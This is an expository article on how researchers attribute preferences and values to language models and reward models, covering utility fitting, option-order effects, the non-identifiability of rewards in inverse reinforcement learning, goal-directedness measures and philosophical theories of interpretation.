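# Attributing stable values to learned AI policies and reward models

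## What it means to ascribe values to a trained model

Researchers often describe AI systems in terms of preferences and values. In this usage, a preference is a ranking of two options that someone ascribes to a system. A value is a preference general enough to account for many particular choices, such as a preference for honesty over comfort. Most of this work concerns large language models, which produce text, and reward models, which grade it. Developers train these systems by adjusting billions of numerical weights, not by writing in values line by line. Researchers then infer a system's preferences and values from its behaviour or from the inside of its network.

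In a much-discussed example, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one life in Japan. They inferred this from hypothetical choices. They showed the model pairs of short descriptions, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options. They then fitted a utility function to the counts, which assigns each outcome a single number to account for all the model's choices, and calculated the exchange rate from those numbers. They also noted that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright.

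The claim that GPT-4o values lives differently by country could mean three things. It could mean that the network contains some state that ranks lives by country and drives what the model does. It could mean that the model would favour Japanese patients if a hospital let it allocate medicine. Or it could mean only that the fitted numbers summarise the model's answers to this one kind of question. A good fit is nearly enough to support the third reading, but the first two need more evidence. Whether the model's own denial counts against them depends on which of its answers one takes to express its values.

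### Policies and reward models

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) outlines the two stages of training a language model. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good responses, and then on human rankings of responses. The finished system is a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible action or response in each situation.

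A reward model usually enters at the ranking step. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model and, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, change its output from text to a single number. They adjust its weights until the responses that people chose tend to get the higher numbers. A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model links scores to choices. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the response scored r₁ is

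1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores predict an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scored response 73 per cent of the time, and a gap of 2 predicts 88 per cent. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score changes no prediction. This is one reason why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading a raw score as an absolute utility. Giving each response a single number also rules out cycles. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this method can express only transitive preferences, where anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. If a group of annotators has cyclic preferences, the reward model fitted to their choices will still rank the responses, even though the group had no such ranking.

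Developers then use the scores to train the policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring responses more probable, with a penalty if the policy drifts too far from an earlier copy of itself. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the reward model as predicting how good a response is, and the language model as learning to produce responses that score well. A value ascribed to a reward model can therefore only be a pattern in its scores, because scoring is all the model does. Some developers leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on the pairs of responses.

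People discussing an AI's values can easily confuse four things that this process keeps separate: the training reward, a reward model's scores, the policy's goal, and a utility function. The training reward is the number that the procedure uses to change the policy's weights. It often comes from a reward model's scores, but a developer can also take it from an automatic check, such as whether code runs. A reward model can score any text, including text that played no part in training. The policy's goal, if it pursues one, is whatever steers it towards the same results as its situation changes. An observer produces the utility function by fitting it to the policy's choices.

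The essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against inferring a trained agent's goal from its reward. When an agent gets reward for picking up trash, the reward strengthens whatever computations led it to do so, such as those for recognising trash and heading towards it. The agent need not come to want reward, and on the essay's account the reward does not measure how good each outcome is either. Millière and Buckner warn of a similar mistake about pretraining, which they call the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to infer, from the fact that training rewarded token prediction, that predicting tokens is all the system does. Mazeika and colleagues caution against confusing reward models with a language model's own values.

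Annotators' preferences, the reward model's scores, the policy's learned behavior, and a utility function fitted to the policy's choices can all differ, so evidence about one is at best indirect evidence about the others. Suppose annotators like accurate answers, and the accurate answers in their data happen to be long. The reward model may end up scoring length. A policy trained on those scores might learn to write long answers, add many caveats, or follow some other habit that went with high scores only on the training prompts. An observer who then asks this policy to choose between pairs of abstract outcomes might fit a utility function that ranks thoroughness highly.

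### The four parts of an interpretive structure

To infer a claim like the one about GPT-4o from behaviour, a researcher has to assume an interpretive structure with four parts: a bearer, a set of options, an instrument and a choice rule.

The bearer of a value is the entity that holds it. "GPT-4o" could mean the model (the trained weights, shared across many conversations), an instance (one running conversation), or the persona (the assistant character the weights play by default). Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, notes that an instrument may not distinguish between the three. Personas played by the same weights can have very different utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues had a language model answer their questions as various American politicians, the utilities of the Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump personas correlated at only 0.13.

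The options are the outcomes that the researcher chooses to compare, and extending the ascription beyond them requires further argument. How the researcher describes them also matters. The template that produced the exchange rate presents two observations about the world and does not state that the people in the unchosen option die, so calling the result a willingness to trade lives adds that assumption. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured twelve models' attitudes to risk in choices between investment portfolios, and they say that the result need not describe behaviour outside such choices.

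Published findings about what models prefer disagree. Hung observes that a reader cannot tell why, because no two of these studies used the same combination of outcomes, models and instrument. The instrument is the way a study elicits preferences, including the wording of the prompt, the form of the answer and the scoring.

The last assumption is the choice rule, which links values to behaviour. The usual rule is that a system picks better options more often, though not always. Buchanan and Foster give this an unusually exact form for language models. A language model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. They prove that this formula is identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice, in which each option has a utility plus a random error. One can therefore read the logits for the answers "A" and "B" as utilities,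 without approximation.

The identity holds for any network that picks tokens by that formula, even an untrained one, so it can't by itself show that a model prefers anything. Buchanan and Foster accept this. They point out that the ranking within a single prompt is transitive by construction, so the real test is whether rankings from separate prompts are consistent with one another.

### Coherence and stability

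A set of choices is coherent if all of them agree with a single ordering or utility function. Mazeika and colleagues define coherence through completeness (the system can compare any two outcomes, even if it is indifferent between them) and transitivity. Among the largest models they tested, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. An ascribed ordering is stable if it persists when the wording, task, instrument or occasion changes.

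A system's choices can be consistent under each wording of a question but reverse when the wording changes. Imagine a program that picks whichever outcome comes earlier in the alphabet if the question contains the word "prefer", and whichever comes later if it contains "choose". Under either wording, its choices are transitive and a utility function fits them without error, but the two utility functions rank the outcomes in opposite orders. Further testing with only one wording would never reveal this.

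The pattern also occurs in real models, though it is less extreme. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) asked language models to choose between films. Their preferences had strong global coherence, and the four large models' rankings stayed similar when the question was rephrased, with average correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. When the models were asked instead which film they would recommend to a general audience, the new rankings correlated with the old at only about 0.26 to 0.31. The paper treats this as confirmation that the two questions measure different things, which seems reasonable, since a critic who loves slow films may well recommend something else to a stranger. But whether the result counts as instability depends on a prior decision about which rewordings should leave the preference unchanged. Someone who had set out to measure "what the model thinks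 of films" would have to count it as instability.

Sensitivity to something clearly irrelevant to the question is harder to excuse. Buchanan and Foster gave each model pairs of identical portfolios and scored how evenly it split its choices between the two labels, from 1 for an even split down to 0 for always choosing the same label. GPT-4o scored 0.009 on this test and a perfect 1.000 on transitivity, although the transitivity score was calculated after the researchers corrected the choices for the position of the options. They argue that a bias between identical portfolios costs nobody any money, and that presentation mostly changes the strength of a preference and seldom its direction. When the options are close, though, the direction can change too.

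### A worked example: the order of the options

Suppose a researcher asks a model to choose between two outcomes, called A and B here regardless of how the prompt labels them. The model picks A in 80 of 100 trials when A is listed first, but in 30 of 100 when A is listed second. A researcher who ran only the first version would report a strong preference for A, and one who ran only the second would report a clear preference for B. Across both versions, the model picks A in 55 per cent of trials.

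A logistic model can separate the outcome from its position. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of picking A divided by the probability of picking B. Let v be the preference for A over B, and let p be the advantage of coming first. Then:

- with A first, v + p = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39
- with A second, v − p = ln(30/70) ≈ −0.85

Half the sum gives a preference of v ≈ 0.27, and half the difference gives a position effect of p ≈ 1.12. Buchanan and Foster apply an equivalent correction to their portfolio choices. In terms of probabilities, the model would pick A about 57 per cent of the time if position had no effect, and would pick the first of two equally good outcomes about 75 per cent of the time. With 100 trials in each order, both estimates have a standard error of about 0.17, so the position effect is certainly there, but the preference might be zero.

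The correction relies on a choice rule, namely that position adds a constant amount to the log-odds. Another rule is just as easy to imagine. The model might ignore the content on some fraction of trials and take whatever comes first, and choose on content the rest of the time. The figures then imply that it ignores content on half the trials and picks A on 60 per cent of the others. Both rules have two free numbers and reproduce the two observed shares exactly, so these data cannot decide between them. Here the disagreement is small. If the model had picked A in 99 of 100 trials with A first, and still in 30 of 100 with A second, it would be hard to ignore:

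| Reading of the choices | Share for A, from 80 and 30 | Share for A, from 99 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both orders | 55% | 64.5% |
| Position adds to the log-odds | 57% | 87% |
| Model sometimes ignores content | 60% | 97% |

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret position effects. Mazeika and colleagues regard them as a way of expressing indifference, in which a model that has no preference but must answer "A" or "B" settles on one letter. As evidence, they show that their utility functions predict choices better after averaging over both orders. This gives their view some support, but one would expect the same improvement if position merely interfered with a real preference.

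An option's letter can also affect a model's answer, and it is easily confused with position because the first option is usually labeled A. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) varied the two separately and found that both affected answers, the letter generally more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that the size of such effects is well established but their direction is still disputed. Telling the model that the order is random does not remove the effects, and for models that return only text, the only remaining remedy is to rearrange the options.

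The statement "the model prefers A" could describe the trained system, or it could reflect structure that the researcher imposes. The same two readings are possible for GPT-4o's exchange rate and for any taste inferred from a reward model's scores. If the statement is descriptive, some fact about the model determines which row of the table is right, and better evidence could in principle reveal it. If the structure is imposed, there is no such fact, and the percentages are products of the method of analysis. On an intermediate view, the statement does describe the system, but only relative to a particular bearer, set of options, instrument and choice rule, so it is incomplete until these are specified.

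## What behaviour can and cannot determine

Inverse reinforcement learning is the best-developed formal method for inferring a system's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for a policy that maximises a given reward function, while the inverse method searches for a reward function that would explain a given policy or records of its behaviour. Computer scientists devised the first algorithms around 2000 to learn tasks from expert demonstrations, and researchers have since tried the method on language models.

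The usual setting has a set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function assigns a number to every step. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

Even when a policy is optimal, many reward functions fit it. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Other ambiguities arise from observing the agent in too few environments. For example, if a building's lift is broken, a visitor who takes the stairs reveals nothing about whether she likes stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that observing optimal behaviour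 across enough different environments can resolve this last kind of ambiguity. Their result concerns agents that may not behave optimally, and for such agents observing more environments need not help.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

People often fail to get what they want because they forget, put things off and misjudge the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore describe an agent by two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p, where the planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner accounts for all of the agent's rationality and irrationality. A pair (p, R) fits the observed policy π whenever p(R) = π. To exclude sampling error, they assume that the observer knows π completely and knows how the environment works.

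Any reward function R then yields π under some planner, such as the planner p that ignores its input and always returns π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, and it isn't worrying by itself. Any body of data fits countless silly theories, which scientists normally discard as needlessly complicated. The important question is whether a preference for simplicity picks out the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

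Take a robot that turns left at every junction of a maze. Three very simple pairs fit it:

| Reading | Reward for left | Reward for right | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes left | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Dislikes left | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Turns left whatever the reward |

No further observation could separate these readings, yet they differ on how well the robot is doing. On the first, it never makes a mistake; on the second, it makes one at every junction; and on the third, there is nothing to get wrong. Someone trying to help the robot would clear the left-hand passages in the first case and block them in the second. A person who looked at the maze might prefer a fourth reading, in which the robot is trying to reach the exit with a poor memory, since keeping left is an old method for getting out of a maze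 without a map.

For agents in general, the argument that simplicity will not find the right pair has four steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a short program recovers the policy by running the planner on the reward. No fitting pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
2. Given the policy, a short program builds each of the three pairs in the table. The reward in the first, for instance, is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. So these degenerate pairs are only slightly more complex than the policy, and close to the minimum.
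3. Reversing both halves of a fitting pair gives another fitting pair, since minimising −R is the same as maximising R. The reversal adds almost no complexity, so simplicity cannot tell a sensible reward function from its exact opposite.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones.

The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express the operations involved briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about people. A reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the shift was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to encode facts like that. The policy itself also doesn't reveal which behaviour counts as a bias.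 Americans and Indians explained the same acts differently, and some participants in another experiment changed their minds about which answer to a decision problem was rational. In the robot's case, the exit-seeking pair has to include the exit and the method for finding it, whereas the habit can be described with little more than the word "left".

### Normative assumptions

An observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions to choose among the pairs. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and they cannot come from observation. Much work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes noisy rationality, meaning that an agent takes better actions more often. Some researchers assume particular defects, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann think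 that noisy rationality is too strong an assumption, because human errors are systematic, and that favouring simpler pairs is too weak. They also point out that people judge one another irrational all the time and often agree, and conclude that people must already share such assumptions.

The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's answers depend on an assumption of this kind. If one reversed their choice rule, so that the model picks worse options more often, and flipped the sign of every utility, the new utilities would fit the answers equally well. That reading is implausible, but only the choice rule excludes it. The essay *Learning values, or defining them?* questions whether a procedure that relies on such assumptions finds a true reward that already existed or defines one.

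### How far the argument reaches

The simplicity result depends on the programming language, as Armstrong and Mindermann concede. In a language designed to represent the true pair with a single symbol, the true pair is the simplest. This only slightly weakens the result, because whoever designs that language must already know which pair is true.

A better objection is that "almost no complexity" can still be enough to matter. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's probability, so a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. If "minimise" took ten more bits to write than "maximise", Occam's razor would determine the sign of the reward. But engineers routinely minimise costs where economists maximise utility, and either group could design a language in which its own term is shorter, so the odds would reflect the choice of language.

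The fourth step is the most open to doubt. Perhaps the shortest description of someone's behaviour uses their actual goals and way of planning, much as the shortest description of the planets' orbits uses the law of gravity. If so, the true pair of goals and planning method is no more complex than the degenerate pairs, and the conjecture fails for that person. It seems more likely to fail for an agent with separate machinery for goals and plans, which a trained network may not have. Even where the conjecture fails, the first three steps imply that the true pair is about as simple as its own reversal and the degenerate pairs, so simplicity still does not select it.

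Other repairs change how simplicity is measured. Limiting the planner's complexity still allows the maximiser with a reward for left, and limiting the reward's complexity still allows the habit. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that one can then explain behaviour in half the states as habit and in the other half as maximisation. They argue that counting running time does not help either. One could instead require a planner to do well for most of the rewards it might receive, which excludes the habit and the minimiser. This rule looks sensible, but it is a normative assumption about planners, so adopting it concedes their point that such assumptions are needed.

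Every fitting pair predicts the same behaviour, so a researcher who only wants predictions can use whichever is convenient. But the pairs give different answers when someone uses the reward to help the agent, to identify which of its actions were mistakes, or to forecast what a more competent version would do. If a helper knows nothing about the reward, then for any policy it adopts, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

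Evidence beyond behaviour can sometimes separate the pairs. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house at poker and must call or fold. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, though he has been playing as if he does. Alice calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think, based on his confidence, that she will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action. Examining her algorithm could show which reward she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above a half. If she wants to lose, it estimates the chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" is an estimate of that chance, and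 the variables inside a trained network have no labels.

Even a complete and correctly labelled algorithm may not be enough to determine what an agent values. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong describes a device whose whole program is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. One can say that the device likes the first button and the switch overrides that preference, that it likes the second and the switch frees it to act on that preference, or that it always does what it likes and the switch changes what it likes. Nothing about the device remains to be discovered, so anyone who prefers one of these descriptions must be relying on something other than facts about the device.

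### Scale, shaping and offsets

Even if we assume that better options are chosen more often, some ambiguity remains, though it is much milder. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out which reward functions cannot be distinguished by various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. The paper treats this ambiguity as harmless if all the indistinguishable functions lead to the same answer to the question at hand.

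Their model of a noisy comparison is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in utility multiplied by a precision β, which sets how sharply choices respond to the gap. Only the product affects the prediction. If a model picks one outcome 73 per cent of the time, the utility gap could be 1 at precision 1 or 0.1 at precision 10. Choices therefore cannot distinguish weak preferences acted on reliably from strong preferences acted on erratically. They still determine the order of the options and the ratios of gaps: if the gap between A and B is twice that between B and C on one scale, it is twice on every scale. They also determine an exchange rate if it comes from asking how much of one good has the same utility as a unit of another. They cannot show that one model cares more about honesty than another unless something fixes the precision of both. Skalse and colleagues take β as known, in which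 case noisy comparisons fix the scale too.

Someone who never erred when comparing options would reveal less about their preferences than someone who sometimes did. Error-free comparisons give only an order. Knowing that someone ranks A over B over C does not tell you whether they would prefer B for certain or a coin toss between A and C, so the order does not always determine the best policy in an environment that involves chance. Noisy comparisons also show how large the gaps between options are, because errors become more frequent as the options get closer in value. But this depends on the errors having exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the sizes of the gaps, and that people's actual choices are unlikely to follow the assumed form perfectly.

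Reward shaping is an ambiguity about where along a path the reward falls. Assign any number Φ(s) to each state, with zero for states where the process ends, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose an agent starts in a yard, walks into a hall, and then walks to an exit, which gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now set the potential Φ to 5 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Entering the hall gives a reward of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and going from the hall to the exit gives 10 − 5 = 5, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Stepping back into the yard gives −5, which after discounting exactly cancels the 4.5 from entering, so walking in and out of the hall adds no net reward.

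Shaping never changes which policies are optimal, even in a new environment, so conclusions about the best course of action hold under either reward. It does undermine the conclusion that the agent values the hall for its own sake rather than as the way to the exit. Although comparing complete routes from the yard cannot distinguish the two rewards, Skalse and colleagues say that comparing fragments of routes can, because a person can then compare the single step into the hall with doing nothing. This assumes that the person counts only the reward within each fragment and ignores where it leads, which people may find hard.

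Another ambiguity becomes serious when the environment changes. If a lever turns on a red or a green light with equal probability, a reward of 10 for red and 0 for green makes pulling it worth 5 on average. So does a reward of 0 for red and 10 for green, or of 5 for each, so all three justify the same behaviour. If the lever is rewired to always turn on the red light, pulling it is worth 10, 0 or 5 respectively. Skalse and colleagues prove that data which depend only on such averages do not constrain the expected reward of actions whose consequences have changed. The result requires that rewards can vary with the state that follows an action. If the environment stays fixed, most of the data sources they study are good enough to find an optimal policy.

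Reward models for language have one more freedom. The constant that one may add to all their scores can even differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. The training loss for one comparison is

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)))],

where x is the prompt, y₁ the response that the annotator chose and y₂ the other. Add any number c(x) to all the scores for one prompt, and it cancels. Scores of 2 and 1 for two answers to a medical question give the same loss as 102 and 101, even if the scores on every other prompt stay where they were. The ranking of the answers to a prompt survives, as does the predicted strength of the preference between them. So does the best policy, since a policy chooses responses and has no say over prompts. But the loss gives no support to a claim that the reward model favours medical questions over requests for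 poems, or to any claim that rests on comparing average scores between prompts. A trained network will show such differences. They come from its starting weights and the way it generalises, and the annotators' choices never tested them. Had the annotators compared an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, their choices would have constrained the two offsets together.

### Measuring goal-directedness

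*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well any candidate goal predicts a policy. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to a system is justified when it helps to predict the system's behaviour.

The calculation starts from a candidate utility function U. For each average utility that some policy could achieve, one finds the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond that degree of success at U. For a single decision, these policies follow the noisy choice rule, with a different precision β for each degree of success. One then picks the β that best predicts the observed policy. MEG is the advantage of this prediction over a blind guess among the n available actions:

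MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/n)],

where π_β is the rule with precision β and the average runs over what the observed policy actually does. If there are several decisions, one adds up their contributions.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or right. Utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting rule does too, which requires β = ln 2. The rule's average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for a coin toss. MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

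A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. The calculation allows β to be negative, which makes the rule favour the worse action and predict this mouse's behaviour perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result by arguing that MEG reflects how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the result could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance. The mouse would then score −0.69 for cheese and +0.69 for the absence of cheese, so the change builds in the assumption that agents maximise.

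The score also depends heavily on which utility functions the researcher tests. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time, and its MEG for cheese is zero. Its MEG rises to 0.69 for a utility function that rewards being on the left. If utilities can depend on the actions themselves, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, so MacDermott and colleagues expect little insight from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. Conversely, a system may score low on every utility function tested because it pursues something the researcher didn't think to include.

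One of their experiments shows that the best-scoring utility function can differ from the one a policy was optimised for. They computed optimal policies for a small grid where an agent must reach a goal region and avoid a cliff, and enlarged the region step by step. MEG for the true reward fell as the task became easier, because more policies would do well. The score stayed high when they searched over many utility functions. The optimal policy heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts it better than the true reward does. A high score is therefore good evidence that some utility function predicts the policy, but weaker evidence that the policy was optimised for that function.

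### As-if goals and beliefs

MEG can be zero because the candidate goals concern chosen features of a known environment. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reports that if an observer may also choose what the system believes about its environment, every system has some goal it pursues perfectly. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. The intentional stance is Dennett's name for treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires in order to predict it.

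The formal version uses only a system's inputs and outputs. An observer ascribes to the system a "teleo-environment", an imagined world that responds to the system's actions and can mark steps as successes, which the system may be unable to see. This world represents the system's beliefs and need not resemble the real one, while success represents the system's goal. The ascription is permissible if no other policy would be more likely to succeed at least once in the imagined world. A trivial ascription is always available because every policy is optimal in a world where success never happens.

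To exclude such cases, one could require the system's policy to be the only optimal one, but McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy, and no other, meets this requirement for some teleo-environment. A policy that acts at random at some point is a mixture of other policies, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. At least one of those must do as well or better, so the random policy is not the only optimum. Conversely, for any deterministic policy, one can imagine a world where success remains possible as long as the system does exactly what the policy does, and becomes permanently impossible after the first deviation. Only that policy is optimal there. The left-turning robot, for instance, behaves as if it believed that a single right turn would make success impossible.

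McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to the hope of telling agents from other systems by behaviour alone, because the only behavioural sign of being uniquely optimal for some goal is determinism. Language models show how little this requirement captures, since a model fails it when it samples each token at random but passes when the same weights always output the most probable token.

They also prove a result about how as-if beliefs change over time. If a policy is optimal in an imagined world, then after some actions and inputs the rest of the policy is optimal in an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, except that it also assumes success has not yet happened, even if it has. For example, a first step might lead, with probability 0.9, to success and a world where only action A can bring a second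 success. Otherwise it leads to failure and a world where only action B can bring a first success. The system cannot tell which outcome occurred. Because only one success counts, the optimal policy takes B, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the system is confident it is in the second world. Ascribing a different world, in which success happens at most once, restores ordinary updating. The beliefs an observer infers therefore depend on the goal ascribed with them.

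The permissible ascriptions need not be equally good. McGregor and colleagues doubt that it would often be useful to explain real behaviour as fear that the first deviation will bring doom, but they have no way of ranking the alternatives. They suspect that limits on what a system can remember or compute may provide one, and such limits do change the results. Suppose a driver must take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always exits, she leaves too early, and if she never exits, she misses it. Tossing a coin at each exit gives her a one in four chance of success, the best possible without memory. The random policy is the only optimal one here because it is compared only with policies that do not require remembering the first exit.

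## Whether ascriptions describe the system or the interpreter's scheme

Any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and ways of planning, so someone who says that a model values honesty has to mean more than that one such combination fits. Philosophers had already met this problem with people. Some concluded that people have beliefs and desires simply because attributing these to them makes good sense of what they do. Others require suitable machinery inside the head, and a few regard talk of a machine's beliefs and desires as a useful pretence. Suppose an assistant frankly tells a hopeful author that her weak novel needs rewriting. These views differ on what would make it true that the assistant values honesty, and on what evidence could show it.

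### Radical interpretation

In the 1970s the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how one could work out what a person believes, wants and means without knowing any of the three in advance. Davidson called this task radical interpretation, and the interpreter has to work out all three together. If the assistant says honest feedback matters most to it and then praises a dull chapter, it may not value honesty, it may think the chapter is good, or it may use "honest" for anything short of an outright lie. An interpreter can't tell which explanation is right from a single exchange, and choosing one affects how they interpret everything else the assistant says.

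Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour, including speech, and starts by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Davidson's view that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes. If the same is true of desires, the assistant values honesty when the best overall reading of its words and actions includes that value. Two interpreters can differ and both be right, as long as each compensates for the difference elsewhere. Davidson compared this to giving a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The comparison works only when one reading can be converted into the other, and "likes turning left" can't be converted into "dislikes turning left but always chooses badly" without changing what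 would help the robot. Charity excludes the second reading, so charity is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) quotes Lewis's statement of the problem, in which the interpreter is given all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system and must solve for his beliefs, desires and meanings. Those facts include the state of Karl's brain, so two people who behave alike could still want different things. Lewis also doubted that two very different solutions could both be perfect. If someone found such a pair, he wrote, it would only prove that philosophers had not yet found all the constraints on a good solution. He called this a credo, and it is closer to a statement of faith than to an argument. Armstrong's button-pressing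 device is a hard case for it, because nothing about the device's mechanism remains to be discovered.

Lewis did not think of interpreting Karl as a real-life task, since nobody knows enough about anyone's brain. Chalmers points out that the task is more realistic for an AI system, because researchers can record its weights, internal activity and history. He calls this version computational interpretation, which means working out a system's attitudes from the algorithm it runs, the states it is in and the relevant facts about its surroundings.

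### Patterns that predict

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita quotes Dennett's instructions for taking the intentional stance. One works out what a rational agent with the system's situation and purpose ought to believe and want, then predicts that the system will act accordingly. Dennett held that any system whose behavior this method predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense.

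According to pure interpretationism, a system has a desire whenever one can interpret it as having that desire. This seems too generous, because one can predict a thermometer's reading by supposing that it wants to report the temperature and believes that the room is at 20 degrees. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use this case to explain William Child's distinction between pure and supplemented interpretationism. The supplemented version adds a background condition. Dennett's condition is that talk of beliefs and desires must explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. The thermometer fails this condition, because knowing that its liquid expands when it warms lets one predict everything that ascribing desires to it does, and also what happens when the glass cracks.

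Child also distinguishes a weaker and a stronger version of the view. On the weaker version, the systems that have desires are the same systems that one can suitably interpret as having them. On the stronger version, having a desire consists in being interpretable in that way. Someone who accepts only the weaker version can still think that desires are inner states, because two different properties can belong to the same things. A stock example in philosophy is having a heart and having kidneys, which are different properties of the same animals.

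Critics complained that the intentional stance turned beliefs and desires into mere conveniences for the observer. Dennett replied in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns* that a pattern exists in data if it allows a description shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone notices it. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 requests for feedback, each time either candidly or with flattery. A bare list of its choices takes 1,000 bits. If it was candid 950 times, stating the rule "it values honesty" and listing the 50 exceptions takes about 286 bits in an efficient code. Coin tosses would almost never allow such a saving, so the pattern is a fact about the assistant's replies.

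Another interpreter might notice that most of the flattered authors were recently bereaved. "It values honesty but spares the bereaved" leaves only 20 exceptions, which take about 141 bits. That is 145 bits fewer than before, roughly the length of "spares the bereaved" at eight bits per character. The two descriptions are therefore about equally long, although they give different predictions of what the assistant will tell the next bereaved author. Dennett accepted that there may be no deeper fact that makes one such description the true one. A longer record would often make one description shorter than the other. But the comparison also depends on how many bits it takes to express bereavement, which varies with the language of description, as it did for planners and rewards.

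### Interpreting a language model

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give three criteria for a good explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. It should be accurate, powerful (it makes predictions in many independently specifiable circumstances), and tractable (its predictions are easy to derive). Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall is tractable but has no power, since nothing besides the fall shows when the apple wants to fall. A friend's desire for coffee predicts that she will buy a cup, stop after several, and perhaps want another tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict her order.

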